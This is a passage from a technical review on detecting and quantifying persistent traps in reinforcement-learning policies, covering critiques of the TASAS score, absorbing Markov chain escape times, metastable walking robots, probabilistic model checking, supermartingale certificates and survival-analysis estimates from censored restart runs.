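On a finite grid, running the policy for M steps is therefore enough to determine whether a candidate is a persistent trap. The twelve-cell grid needs 11 steps, and a 20×20 grid needs at most 400. A program can usually stop much earlier, at the first repeated cell.

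With a shorter horizon, E = 0 may only mean that the policy is slow. In the twelve-cell grid, a restart from B1 with a horizon of three steps ends one move short of the goal. That restart would give B1 a persistence factor of 1, the same as the loop.

Nasir and Zenati don't report their horizon or the size of their grids, so this ambiguity affects every non-zero TASAS in the table. They also interpret the scores inconsistently. They say that the simple-wall policy, with a TASAS of 0.0544, is free of persistent traps, but that a score of 0.0550 for scattered blocks indicates a minor but persistent trap. Both policies have a trap if the horizon was at least M, and neither score proves one if it was shorter. In the U-shaped world, the score is higher than both, at 0.0727, yet they conclude that the peaks are waypoints.

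The table also puts an upper limit on α, which the paper doesn't give either. A significant peak is at least α times as high as the goal's, and since E is 0 or 1, a peak that fails the restart test adds its full height to TASAS. Any TASAS above 0 is therefore at least α. The lowest value in the table is 0.0501, so α was at most 0.0501 if it was the same throughout.

If α was 0.05, a natural choice, then every TASAS below 0.1, including all three values at the end of training, comes from a single failed peak. In the simple-wall world, a peak 10% lower would have missed the threshold, and the policy would have scored a perfect 0. The difference between 0 and 0.05 could easily come from the threshold rather than the policy.

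### LunarLander and the missing six variables

Nasir and Zenati then tested ready-made policies for three continuous control tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and in Pendulum, the policy has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. Both policies scored 0 on ASAS and TASAS. An ASAS of 0 means that the histogram had no significant peaks outside the goal, so there were no candidates to restart the policy from. A policy with a trap could also score 0 if the trap caught too few runs or spread them over too many cells.

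For LunarLander, both scores were 3.9038. No restart from any significant peak reached the goal, and Nasir and Zenati conclude that the peaks are persistent traps and the policy is demonstrably unsafe. But in a continuous space, no number of steps without reaching the goal makes failure certain, so this conclusion again depends on a horizon they don't report.

A further problem with the restart states is that the histogram shows only two of the eight state variables in LunarLander, whereas it shows both in MountainCar and Pendulum. A peak in the LunarLander histogram therefore doesn't show the craft's speed or angle there. The other six variables were zero at the start of every run, so the starts formed a two-dimensional slice of the state space, which the craft leaves as soon as it moves.

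A restart needs all eight values. If the other six are again set to zero, the restart may begin in a state where no run ever ended. For example, if a craft is falling fast when time runs out, the restart places a motionless, upright craft at the same point, and the policy may land it easily. Conversely, a craft that was drifting towards the pad might have landed a few seconds later, but the same policy may hover in place if it restarts with no speed.

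In a simulator, the tester can fix this by saving the complete state at the end of each run and restarting from it. In a deterministic system, this is the same as letting the original run continue, so the restart test becomes a test with a longer time limit. It also makes the N restarts useful, because they can start from different states. If 40 runs ended in one cell of the histogram with different speeds and angles, the tester can continue all 40, and E becomes the share that go on to reach the goal, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

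The slice also affects which traps the test finds. An ordinary LunarLander episode starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push, so in ordinary use this policy would probably never reach many of the motionless starts elsewhere. A trap that catches only those starts is a real flaw, but calling the policy unsafe because of it requires some evidence that the craft reaches them.

### Did the return really miss it?

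Nasir and Zenati say their method finds critical flaws in policies that appear successful on reward alone. This is plausible for the reasons given at the start, but they report no returns, so they don't test the claim.

The LunarLander policy was trained with TD3 and came from the Hugging Face Hub, a public library of trained models. The paper doesn't identify which policy on the Hub it was, so readers can't match it to a published return. The returns of other policies give only a rough idea of what it might have scored. For example, araffin's model page, *SAC Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2*, lists a mean return of 251.89 ± 71.75 for a policy trained on the same task with SAC. A score of 200 usually counts as solving the task, so the SAC policy looks good on its mean alone.

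The spread is less reassuring. If 71.75 is a standard deviation, nine runs at about 276 and one at about 37 would produce these figures. Many other patterns would too, most without any trap. But someone who looked at the individual returns would have a reason to investigate the worst ones, even without a histogram of end states.

To test the claim properly, a tester would need to measure the same policy's returns from ordinary starts and its escape ratios from the candidates. If the returns were high and steady while several candidates failed, the claim would hold for that policy. If the returns varied widely, the tester could already suspect a problem from the returns alone, and the restarts would mainly help to explain it.

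### Escape from traps that someone chose in advance

Zheng and Mei (2025), in *Memory-Augmented Potential Field Theory*, compare controllers by choosing the traps first and then measuring escape from them. They build on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random sequences of actions at every step and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. They add a memory of places where the controller got stuck, and those places then repel it.

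They define a trap state by two conditions. The expected return from it must be less than half of the maximum achievable, and the agent must stay in a small neighbourhood for at least 50 steps without improvement. The escape rate is the percentage of trials from such states that end in a successful escape. (This is a share of trials, like the escape ratio above, and not a probability per step.)

| Method | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
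|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with memory | 89.2% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 72.3% |
| SAC | 65.7% | 58.3% | 51.5% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 59.4% | 52.7% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
| Plain MPPI | 48.3% | 41.6% | 36.2% | 29.4% |

Only SAC and PPO are learned policies here, and both had just 2,000 steps of experience, far less than they normally need, so these results are weak evidence of how often a well-trained policy escapes. Methods can rank differently by escape rate than by average return. On all four tasks, SAC escaped more often than plain MPPI but had a lower average return. On Humanoid, for example, SAC's average return was 937 and plain MPPI's was 2,914.

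The definition of a trap has two weaknesses. First, it depends on what the agent does, so a state can be a trap for one controller and harmless for another. Comparing controllers therefore depends on whose traps are used as starting points. Second, the definition depends on the return. An agent circling in the CoastRunners lagoon would hardly qualify as trapped, since it scores better than human players. In Pendulum, where rewards are never positive, the condition on the return excludes almost nothing. If the best achievable return is −100, half of it is −50, which the agent can never reach.

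Zheng and Mei also count how often each method runs into traps in ordinary episodes, which the escape rate doesn't measure. On Humanoid, 8.1% of episodes with plain MPPI contained a trap state, compared with 2.8% with memory. If those traps were as hard to leave as the preset ones, about 8.1% × 70.6% ≈ 5.7% of plain MPPI's episodes would get stuck permanently, against 2.8% × 27.7% ≈ 0.8% with memory. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of traps may well differ, but it is closer to what a user would want to know than the trap frequency or the escape rate alone.

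Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, instead measures escape latency, the average number of steps an agent stays in a trap zone after entering it. The zone is a 5×5 area in the middle of a 20×20 grid. Every action there brings a penalty, but the agent can walk out at any time. Shahid scores arrival at the goal separately, as a success rate.

A DQN agent, with or without a curiosity reward, stayed in the trap zone for nearly the whole episode and almost never reached the goal. Shahid's agent adds a network that estimates "helplessness" from recent penalties. When the estimate is high and the agent is in the zone, the system overrides the policy with a random move. This agent left the zone much sooner and usually reached the goal. But the override rule uses the zone's location, so the result doesn't show that the agent could escape an unmarked trap.

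Latency can be misleading because episodes end after 500 steps. An agent that enters the zone at step 450 and never leaves has a latency of about 50. One that enters at step 20 and leaves after 60 steps has a latency of 60, which looks worse. The average also excludes episodes in which the agent never enters the zone, so a policy gets no credit for avoiding it.

### Choosing the target set

These measures disagree partly because they use different target sets, the states that count as having escaped. Nasir and Zenati require the policy to reach the goal, while Shahid's latency requires it only to leave the zone. Zheng and Mei's theorem counts leaving a ball around the remembered point as escape, but in their tests on a simulated drone, the policy must succeed at the task from a difficult starting configuration.

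These choices can lead to opposite results for the same run. In the twelve-cell grid, a restart from C1 moves to C2 after one step. The escape ratio is 1, with an escape time of one step, if escape means leaving C1, but the ratio is 0 if escape means reaching the goal. A candidate from a histogram is often a single cell, so leaving it is weak evidence that the policy isn't trapped. The tester would first have to find the whole loop and then check whether the policy leaves it.

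One of Shahid's additional tests, the "Teleporter Trap", shows the same problem on a larger scale. Any action in the zone sends the agent back to the start, so every visit to the zone lasts one step, the lowest latency possible. But if a deterministic policy's path from the start runs through the zone, the agent will repeat that path for ever. The trap is then the whole loop from the start to the zone and back, most of which lies outside the zone.

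Shahid reports success rates for this test, which are the better measure here. The baseline agents never reached the goal, but the agent with the helplessness network often did. Its special random moves can't be the direct cause of this success, because they occur only inside the zone, where every move has the same result. Either its policy had learned to avoid the zone, or ordinary exploration led it around the zone.

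Enlarging the target set never lowers the escape ratio or lengthens the escape time. If set A lies entirely inside set B, a run that reaches A has also reached B, at the same step or earlier. The goal lies outside any trap, so using "anywhere outside the trap" as the target always gives a result at least as favourable as using "the goal".

The gap between the escape ratio for leaving the candidate region and the ratio for reaching the goal is the share of restarts that leave but don't reach the goal before the horizon. For example, if 100 restarts with varied starting states include 20 that stay in the region, 50 that leave it but don't reach the goal in time, and 30 that reach the goal, the escape ratio is 0.8 for leaving and 0.3 for reaching the goal. A tester who records only the 0.3 might spend weeks fixing the candidate, although 50 of the 70 failures happen elsewhere, while one who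 records only the 0.8 might miss those 50 failures.

A policy may also leave a region only temporarily. Under the simplest definition, it has reached the target set even if it goes straight back in. Requiring the run to stay outside for, say, 50 consecutive steps removes most such cases, but a loop that spends longer than that outside will still count as an escape.

A target based on the task's goal still needs a precise definition. In LunarLander, a goal region defined only by position includes a craft that flies over the pad at full speed or crashes into it. Requiring low speed, a level angle and contact with both legs restricts the target to actual landings, and can lower the escape ratio but not raise it. Tasks such as walking have no final goal, so the tester has to define a target. For a humanoid that starts on the ground, the target could be to keep its torso above a certain height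 for 100 steps.

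## Calculating and bounding escape times from a model

A restart test measures escape by running the policy. A tester who knows the probability of every transition can instead solve a set of linear equations. The solution gives the exact average escape time and the chance of leaving by each exit. The tester can do this directly for grid worlds and board games with known randomness. For a simulated robot, the tester first has to build an approximate model, and the escape times calculated from it can be far from the true ones.

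### The absorbing chain

A fixed policy turns a task into a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. To study escape, the tester makes every target state absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there. Bad endings such as a crash are absorbing too. The remaining states are transient if each has a path to an absorbing state.

Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and R the matrix of probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. Let tᵢ be the expected number of steps from transient state i until absorption. A run from i takes one step, and with probability Qᵢⱼ it then has an expected tⱼ steps left. So

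tᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ tⱼ, or t = (I − Q)⁻¹ **1**,

where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The same reasoning gives the probability Bᵢₖ that a run from i ends in absorbing state k. Either it goes there at once or it moves to another transient state and ends in k from there, so

Bᵢₖ = Rᵢₖ + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Bⱼₖ, or B = (I − Q)⁻¹ R.

Here is a trap with two states and two exits.

```
           to 1    to 2    goal    crash
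from 1     0.9     0.1     0       0
from 2     0.8     0       0.15    0.05
```

The equations for the escape times are t₁ = 1 + 0.9t₁ + 0.1t₂ and t₂ = 1 + 0.8t₁. Their solution is t₁ = 55 and t₂ = 45.

The inverse matrix explains where these numbers come from:

```
(I − Q)⁻¹ =   50   5
              40   5
```

Each entry is an expected number of visits. A run from state 1 spends an average of 50 steps in state 1 and 5 in state 2 before it escapes. Each visit to state 2 has a 0.2 chance of leading out, so the run makes five such visits on average. It spends an average of ten steps in state 1 before each one, so the expected escape time is 5 × (10 + 1) = 55 steps.

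Multiplying the inverse by R gives exit probabilities of 0.75 for the goal and 0.25 for the crash from either state. The escape time alone doesn't show that a quarter of escapes end in the crash. If the target set contains only the goal, the expected time to reach it is infinite because a quarter of the runs never do.

The equations also show when a trap has no exit, because I − Q then cannot be inverted. For the loop in the twelve-cell grid, they become t₁ = 1 + t₂ and t₂ = 1 + t₁, which have no solution.

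### The long-run escape rate

An average of 55 steps doesn't tell a tester how many runs are still stuck after 100. Powers of Q do, because the entries in row i of Qⁿ add up to the probability that a run from state i is still inside after n steps. For runs from state 1, the results are:

| Steps | Still inside | At the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
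| 100 | 15.7% | 63.2% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 73.2% | 24.4% |

The escape rate is the probability that a run still in the trap escapes on the next step. It converges quickly, and from state 1 it is 0 on the first step, 0.02 on the second, 0.0184 on the third and 0.0185 from then on. The limit is 1 − λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. For the two-state trap, λ solves λ² − 0.9λ − 0.08 = 0, so λ ≈ 0.9815.

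The rate levels off because the runs still inside settle into fixed proportions, about 90.8% in state 1 and 9.2% in state 2, regardless of where they started. These proportions are called the quasi-stationary distribution. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) explains that this distribution is the left eigenvector of Q for the eigenvalue λ, scaled to sum to 1. A run that starts from it is still inside after n steps with probability exactly λⁿ. Only runs in state 2 can leave, with probability 0.2 per step, so a hand calculation gives the same rate, 0.092 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0185.

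*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states the theorem behind this for a finite trap in which every state can reach every other. If the agent strictly alternates between two cells and can leave from only one of them, the proportions and the escape rate keep alternating, although λ still gives the right average decay. If the trap consists of separate parts, each part has its own eigenvalue, as *Quasi-stationarity and quasi-ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains with absorbing boundaries moving periodically* (2017) sets out. Suppose a model contains two unconnected traps with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.99. The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is 0.99, which gives an escape rate of 0.01 per step, but runs in the trap with eigenvalue 0.9 leave at a rate of 0.1. A tester should therefore calculate λ for each trap separately.

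Saglam and Byl (2018) work out how much individual escape times vary in *First Passage Value*. For a system that starts in the quasi-stationary distribution, the mean escape time is M = 1/(1 − λ) and the standard deviation is M√λ. When escape is rare, λ is close to 1, so the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. In the two-state trap, M is about 54 steps and the standard deviation is about 53.6.

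They also give bounds on the escape time for a chosen level of confidence. When escape is rare and the mean escape time is M, about 90% of runs take longer than 0.1M and about 90% take less than 2.3M. One of their examples is an imaginary traveller who moves at random between European cities until reaching Istanbul. The journey takes 10,823 days on average, but one in ten ends within about 1,140 days and one in ten lasts more than about 24,900. About 37% of journeys last longer than the mean.

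Saglam and Byl also propose a "memory constant" to measure how soon the starting state stops mattering. It equals (1 − λ)/(1 − |λ′|), where λ′ is the next largest eigenvalue of Q. The constant is about 0.02 for the two-state trap, so a single escape rate describes the trap well. It is 0.37 for an earlier version of the traveller's tour, which has a mean of about 7.5 days. The expected time in that version ranges from about 1 to 11 days depending on the starting city, so a single number for the whole tour would be misleading.

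The same method works for other quantities that add up over transitions, such as energy or distance. Replacing the 1 in the equation for tᵢ with the expected amount for the next step gives the expected total before escape. A tester could use this to calculate how much battery a robot is expected to use before it gets out of a trap.

### How long a robot walks before it falls

Researchers who study walking robots use the same equations, but they want the escape time to be long. The transient states make up the gait, and the absorbing state is a fall. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, call such a gait metastable, meaning that it can last a very long time but random ground will eventually cause a fall. They measure the gait by its mean first-passage time, the expected number of steps before the fall.

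Their simplest machine is a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. Whenever a spoke stands upright, the speed is the only thing that matters for what follows. They divided the speeds into 250 values and calculated the next speed for each of 601 possible slopes, which gave them the transition matrix. With an average slope of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°, λ was 0.999998446 and the mean first-passage time about 643,600 steps. (The papers on walking keep the fallen state in the matrix. It adds an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so they call this one λ₂.)

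Building the whole matrix took about 150,000 simulated steps, while simulating one wheel until it fell would take over 600,000 on average. The starting speed made almost no difference, since about half of its influence disappeared with each step. Most falls happened suddenly at ordinary speeds rather than after the wheel had slowed almost to a stop. The method stops working for escape times above about 10¹⁴ steps, because the eigenvalue is then too close to 1 for ordinary computer arithmetic.

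Byl and Tedrake also analysed a two-legged walker with no motor. It lasted about 180,000 steps when the slope had a standard deviation of 0.5°. At 1.0°, they report 390 steps in one place and about 20 in another. By either figure, doubling the standard deviation shortened the walk by a factor of more than 400.

Later studies applied the method to learned gaits. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) trained a simulated biped with PPO and recorded its state each time the left foot landed. From every recorded state, they simulated one gait cycle for each push in a fixed set. They recorded the resulting state if it was further than a chosen distance from every state already recorded, and repeated the process until no new states appeared. The recorded states form a mesh that covers only states the robot can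 reach, so it is far smaller than a grid over the whole state space.

One policy was trained without pushes and the other with them. In the test, 60% of gait cycles included a 1,000-newton push lasting 0.008 seconds. The first policy lasted about 32 cycles before falling, and the second about 10,467. Without any pushes, the first policy appeared never to fall, so its return on flat ground would not have revealed this weakness. Each policy had the highest reward among several training runs, so the size of the gap may partly depend on which two were picked.

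Once the mesh exists, the tester can change the probability of each push without rerunning any simulations. When Talele and Byl reduced the share of cycles with a push from 60% to 20%, the first policy's expected time rose from 32 to 117 cycles. For the second policy, with pushes of 600 newtons, the calculated time was infinite with only forward pushes or only backward pushes, but 32,260 cycles with both. A mixture can evidently take the robot to states that neither kind of push reaches alone, so a tester who tries disturbances one at a time could wrongly conclude that a policy never leaves a trap.

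Talele and Byl don't compare these times with long simulations, but a later paper, *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gillen and Byl, 2020), does so for a one-legged hopper. The mean number of steps before a fall was 110.2 when calculated from the finest mesh, but 85 in 2,500 simulated runs, with a standard deviation of 80. The standard error of the simulated mean is 80/√2,500 = 1.6 steps, so chance can't explain a gap of 25. One likely cause is that the mesh treats all the states in a small box as one. Another is that the mesh used 100 fixed pushes, while the simulation drew new ones each time. Gillen and Byl found that the estimate seemed to approach the simulated value as the boxes shrank. The simulated standard deviation is close to the mean, as the theory predicts.

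They also point out that as robots become more stable, the eigenvalue formula becomes more accurate and direct simulation takes more computation. The method is therefore most useful for the robots on which it is hardest to check. A 30% error hardly matters when comparing policies that last 32 and 10,467 cycles, but it would matter to anyone who needs the actual time.

The size of the mesh is the main obstacle. If the reachable states fill a region of dimension n, halving the box size multiplies the number of mesh states by about 2ⁿ. For a full grid over the hopper's 12 dimensions, this factor would be 4,096. For one of the learned policies it was about 14, because the gait keeps returning to a region with a measured dimension of only 3.83. Gillen and Byl reduced the dimension to 3.16, and the factor to about 9, by adding a reward term that favours compact motion. Across agents, combining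 this reward with noise during training cut the average mesh from about 2,975 states to 297 at the same box size. Both methods change how the policy is trained, so they don't help someone who has to test a finished policy as it is.

In *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation*, Er and Ankaralı (2022) reduce the number of simulations rather than the number of states. For each mesh state, they simulate a few carefully chosen noise values, calculate the mean and variance of the results, and assume that the next state is normally distributed with that mean and variance. On a hopper that moves only up and down, they needed 660 simulations instead of 6.6 million and obtained λ = 0.9877 instead of 0.9917. These eigenvalues differ by only 0.4%, but the expected escape times, 1/(1 − λ), are about 81 and 120 steps, so the shortcut underestimates the time by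 a third. With any method, a small error in an eigenvalue near 1 causes a large error in the escape time.

For a two-legged robot with ten state variables, they kept only the angular velocity of the body. As with the LunarLander histogram, this hides any differences in the variables they left out. Byl and Tedrake suggest another way to avoid the mesh. The mean first-passage time is the return of a policy that receives a reward of 1 for every step before the fall, so standard methods for estimating returns can estimate it from experience, without a transition matrix.

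Work outside robotics uses the same mathematics. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) models a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a Markov chain that moves easily within clusters of states and rarely between them. *Learning Metastable Dynamics* (2026) studies the server systems behind cloud computing. Its method uses recorded behaviour to learn a linear operator, which serves as the equivalent of the transition matrix, and looks for a gap between the operator's eigenvalues. A wide gap means that changes between modes of operation are much slower than changes within one, so the method could suggest candidate traps in a system whose equations are unknown.

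### Model checking

Probabilistic model checkers automate these calculations. The tester supplies a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, together with a policy and a property to check. The tool COOL-MC connects learned policies to Storm, a widely used model checker. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), COOL-MC starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to to the model. Storm then calculates the probability that the property holds. For a restart test, the tester would use the candidate as the initial state.

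The policy can be a large neural network, because the tool only uses the network's choice in each state. The number of reachable states limits the method. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends it to policies that choose their actions at random. The model then combines the randomness of the policy with that of the environment. The extended method works with any learning algorithm, provided the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any memory the policy has, as with the enumeration of grid states.

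Testers have to be precise about the property, which they write in a formal language such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Three statements about the goal sound alike:

- `P>0 [F goal]` means that the goal is possible. It is true in both states of the two-state trap, and it remains true for as long as a run stays inside.
- `P=? [F goal]` asks for the probability of ever reaching the goal. The answer is 0.75.
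- `P=? [F<=100 goal]` asks for the probability of reaching it within 100 steps. From state 1, the answer is 0.632.

To answer the last query, the checker works backwards. It starts with a probability of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of its successors, weighted by their probabilities. After one round, state 2 has a value of 0.15 and state 1 still has 0. After two rounds, state 1 has 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. A hundred rounds give 0.632.

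If "the goal remains possible" holds in every state that a run can reach, a finite chain reaches the goal with probability 1, but it may take an extremely long time. Suppose there are N transient states and every possible transition has probability at least p. From any transient state, a run escapes within N steps with probability at least pᴺ, so the expected escape time is at most N/pᴺ. For the two-state trap, with both exits in the target set, p = 0.05 and the bound is 800 steps, compared with a true value of 55. With 20 states and the same p, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁷ steps. A policy can therefore satisfy the property and still have a persistent trap in practice, so a tester should ask for the probability of reaching the goal by a stated step.

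A model checker can also find the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* uses this value as a reference for judging policies that language models write. For a trap, a value of 0 means that no policy could leave it. From the loop in the twelve-cell grid, the policy reaches the goal with probability 0, while the best possible policy reaches it with probability 1.

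### Certificates for continuous spaces

In a continuous space, the tester can't list the states, but can still prove an upper bound on the escape time. The proof needs a function V that is never negative and that falls by at least some c > 0 per step, on average, everywhere outside the target set:

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) − c.

Here s′ is the state that follows s. Let T be the escape time. Over the first n steps, V falls by an expected total of at least c times the expected number of steps before escape. It starts at V(s) and can't go below 0, so it can't fall by more than V(s). This means that c × E[min(T, n)] ≤ V(s) for every n, and so

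E[T] ≤ V(s)/c.

Papers on the subject call such a V a supermartingale certificate. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current one.

For the two-state trap, one choice of V is 120 in state 1, 100 in state 2 and 0 at both exits. From state 1, the expected next value is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118, a fall of 2. From state 2, it is 0.8 × 120 = 96, a fall of 4. c is the smaller fall, 2, so the expected escape time from state 1 is at most 120/2 = 60 steps. The true value is 55, and the bound would be exact if V were equal to t. Checking the certificate only requires looking one step ahead from each state, without solving equations or following a run to its end.

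A trap with no exit can't have a certificate. In the twelve-cell loop, for example, V would have to fall from C1 to C2 and again from C2 to C1, which is impossible. A search may also fail to find a certificate for a policy that always escapes, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is a trap.

V is usually a neural network. A learner trains it on sampled states and penalizes it wherever the expected fall is too small. A verifier then checks the whole region, and any state where the condition fails goes back to the learner as a new training example. The check can't rely on samples alone, because V might rise between them. One solution is to check a grid of points and bound how fast the expected change in V can vary. If it varies by at most K per unit of distance and every state lies within h of a grid point, an expected fall of at least c + Kh at every grid point guarantees an expected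 fall of at least c everywhere.

Dimension is again a problem, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 200 points for each of its eight variables, LunarLander would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ checks. Verifiers can use coarser cells where V falls steeply, which reduces the number of checks but doesn't stop the exponential growth. Networks with large K need smaller cells, and therefore more checks.

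The basic certificate bounds the time to leave by any exit, including the crash. A second function, W, can bound the probability of a bad exit. For the two-state trap, let W be 1 in both states, 4 at the crash and 0 at the goal. From state 2, the expected next value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1, so W doesn't rise on average. A run that starts where W = 1 therefore reaches the crash, where W = 4, with probability at most 1/4. Since V guarantees that every run eventually leaves, the run reaches the goal with probability at least 3/4.

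*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a single function for both purposes in systems that change continuously in time. If its conditions hold, the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe region with probability at least 1 − 1/β, where β corresponds to the 4 in the example. The method also trains the controller and its certificate together, so the conditions guide the controller towards provable behaviour. This suits someone designing a controller, but the guarantee applies to the new controller, not to an existing policy that someone wants to test.

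Many certificates cover an unlimited time, but a tester usually needs a bound for a stated number of steps. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) presents certificates that can change from step to step and give a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely, over either a finite or an infinite horizon. An expected escape time also gives a finite-horizon bound, though a cruder one. By Markov's inequality, if the expected escape time is at most 60 steps, the probability that a run is still inside the trap after 600 steps is at most 10%. For the two-state trap, the true probability is about 0.001%.

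All these proofs assume that the tester knows the transition probabilities or has a reliable bound on them. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that samples alone can't certify that a policy will reach its goal with probability 1. No matter how many runs succeed, a transition too rare to have appeared yet might lead to a state with no exit. The paper therefore assumes a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, which makes it possible to learn and check a certificate for the expected time. If that bound is 0.01, for example, 459 samples of the same state and action have less than a 1% chance of missing a given possible transition. Tasks with continuous noise have no such bound, because possible outcomes can have probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

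## Estimating escape times from a limited number of runs

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a tester has to estimate escape times from restarts of limited length. Suppose the tester restarts a stochastic policy 200 times from varied states in a candidate region and runs it for up to 1,000 steps each time. Of these runs, 120 escape, after 100 steps on average, and 80 are still inside after 1,000 steps. These 80 runs are censored, meaning the tester knows only that each would take more than 1,000 steps to escape, if it escaped at all.

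The mean escape time of 100 steps covers only the 120 runs that escaped and leaves out the 80 slowest runs. A shorter test would lower it further. If half of the 120 escapes came at step 50 and the rest after step 75, a test that stopped at step 75 would give a mean of 50 and make the policy look twice as fast.

### What a finite test can measure

Let T be the escape time. The tester could report:

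- the escape probability by step n, P(T ≤ n)
- the escape rate at step n, P(T = n | T ≥ n), which is the chance of escaping on that step for a run that is still inside
- the mean escape time, E[T].

A test with a horizon of 1,000 steps can estimate the escape probability and the escape rate at any step up to 1,000. It can't estimate the mean escape time if many runs are still inside at the end, because the mean depends on when those runs would leave. The mean is E[T] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …. The terms before P(T > 1,000) add up to the average number of steps a run spent inside during the test, which is (120 × 100 + 80 × 1,000)/200 = 460. P(T > 1,000) adds another 0.4, and the test has no data on the later terms.

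| After step 1,000, the 80 runs would | Mean escape time |
|---|---|
| all escape on the next step | 460 steps |
| escape with probability 1 in 10,000 per step | 4,460 steps |
| never escape | infinite |

The data fit all three equally well. Statisticians call the 460 steps a restricted mean, which is a fair summary if reported with its horizon. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this kind of mean for language-model agents, with a horizon of 20 steps.

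Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a single bad run can disprove a claim that something bad never happens, but disproving a claim that something good eventually happens takes a formal argument. "The policy eventually escapes" is a claim of the second type, so the 80 runs cannot disprove it. They do disprove the claim that the policy always escapes within 1,000 steps.

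### The constant-rate estimate and its check

If the escape rate is the same at every step and for every start, the best estimate of it is the number of escapes divided by the total number of steps inside:

120 / (120 × 100 + 80 × 1,000) = 120/92,000 ≈ 0.0013 per step.

The mean escape time would then be 92,000/120 ≈ 767 steps. This estimate handles the censored runs properly, but it depends entirely on the escape rate being constant, which the tester should check. At a constant rate of 0.0013, (1 − 0.0013)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 27% of the runs, or 54 out of 200, would still be inside at the end, but 80 runs (40%) are. Chance would typically move the count by about six runs, which is too few to explain a gap of 26, so the mean of 767 steps is not usable.

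### The survival curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimate does not assume a constant escape rate. It estimates the probability S(t) that a run is still inside the trap after step t. At each step where escapes occur, let n be the number of runs still inside just before the step and d the number that escape. Then S(t) is the product of 1 − d/n over all such steps up to t.

To keep the table short, suppose that the 120 escapes came at only three times: 60 at step 50, 30 at step 100 and 30 at step 200. The average escape time is still 100 steps.

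| Step | Inside just before (n) | Escapes (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 60 | 140/200 | 70% |
| 100 | 140 | 30 | 110/140 | 55% |
| 200 | 110 | 30 | 80/110 | 40% |

After step 200, the curve stays at 40% until the horizon. In the first 200 steps, the runs spent a total of 28,000 steps inside and 120 of them escaped. The other 80 then spent another 64,000 steps inside without escaping. This suggests that some restarts never escape, in which case the mean escape time is infinite. A very low escape rate would produce the same flat curve, so the next step is to continue the 80 runs from their saved states.

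The escape rate can fall over time even if no individual run becomes more stuck. If some starting points lead to escape and others don't, the runs that can escape leave early, and those that can't make up a growing share of the runs that remain.

With a single horizon for all runs, S(1,000) is 80/200. The method becomes more useful when runs stop at different times. Suppose a computer failure stops 70 of the 140 remaining runs at step 75. Of the other 70, 15 escape at step 100 and 15 at step 200, which leaves 40. Counting the 70 interrupted runs as stuck gives 110/200 = 55%, and leaving them out gives 40/130 = 31%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 140/200 × 55/70 × 40/55 = 40%, as before, because each run counts for as long as the tester observed it.

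This works only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to when it would have escaped, an assumption that *NeuralSurv* (2025) states formally. A computer failure usually meets this condition. A tester who stops runs because they look stuck violates it, and the estimate will then overstate the chance of escape.

If the target set contains only the goal, a crashed run can never reach it, so the tester must not treat that run as censored, as if it might still escape. Suppose the 30 runs that left at step 100 all crashed. Then 90 of the 200 runs, or 45%, reached the goal, but a Kaplan–Meier calculation that censors the crashes gives 1 − 140/200 × 80/110 ≈ 49%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the correct 45%. At each step it multiplies the share of all runs still inside by the fraction of them that reach the goal, and it adds up the results: 1 × 60/200 + 0.55 × 30/110 = 0.45.

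*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends this estimator for AI agents and argues that the obstacle is a lack of data rather than a statistical problem, since evaluations seldom record the outcome of each attempt. For each run of a restart test, the tester should record at least the starting state, the last step and how the run ended.

### Intervals, and what zero escapes mean

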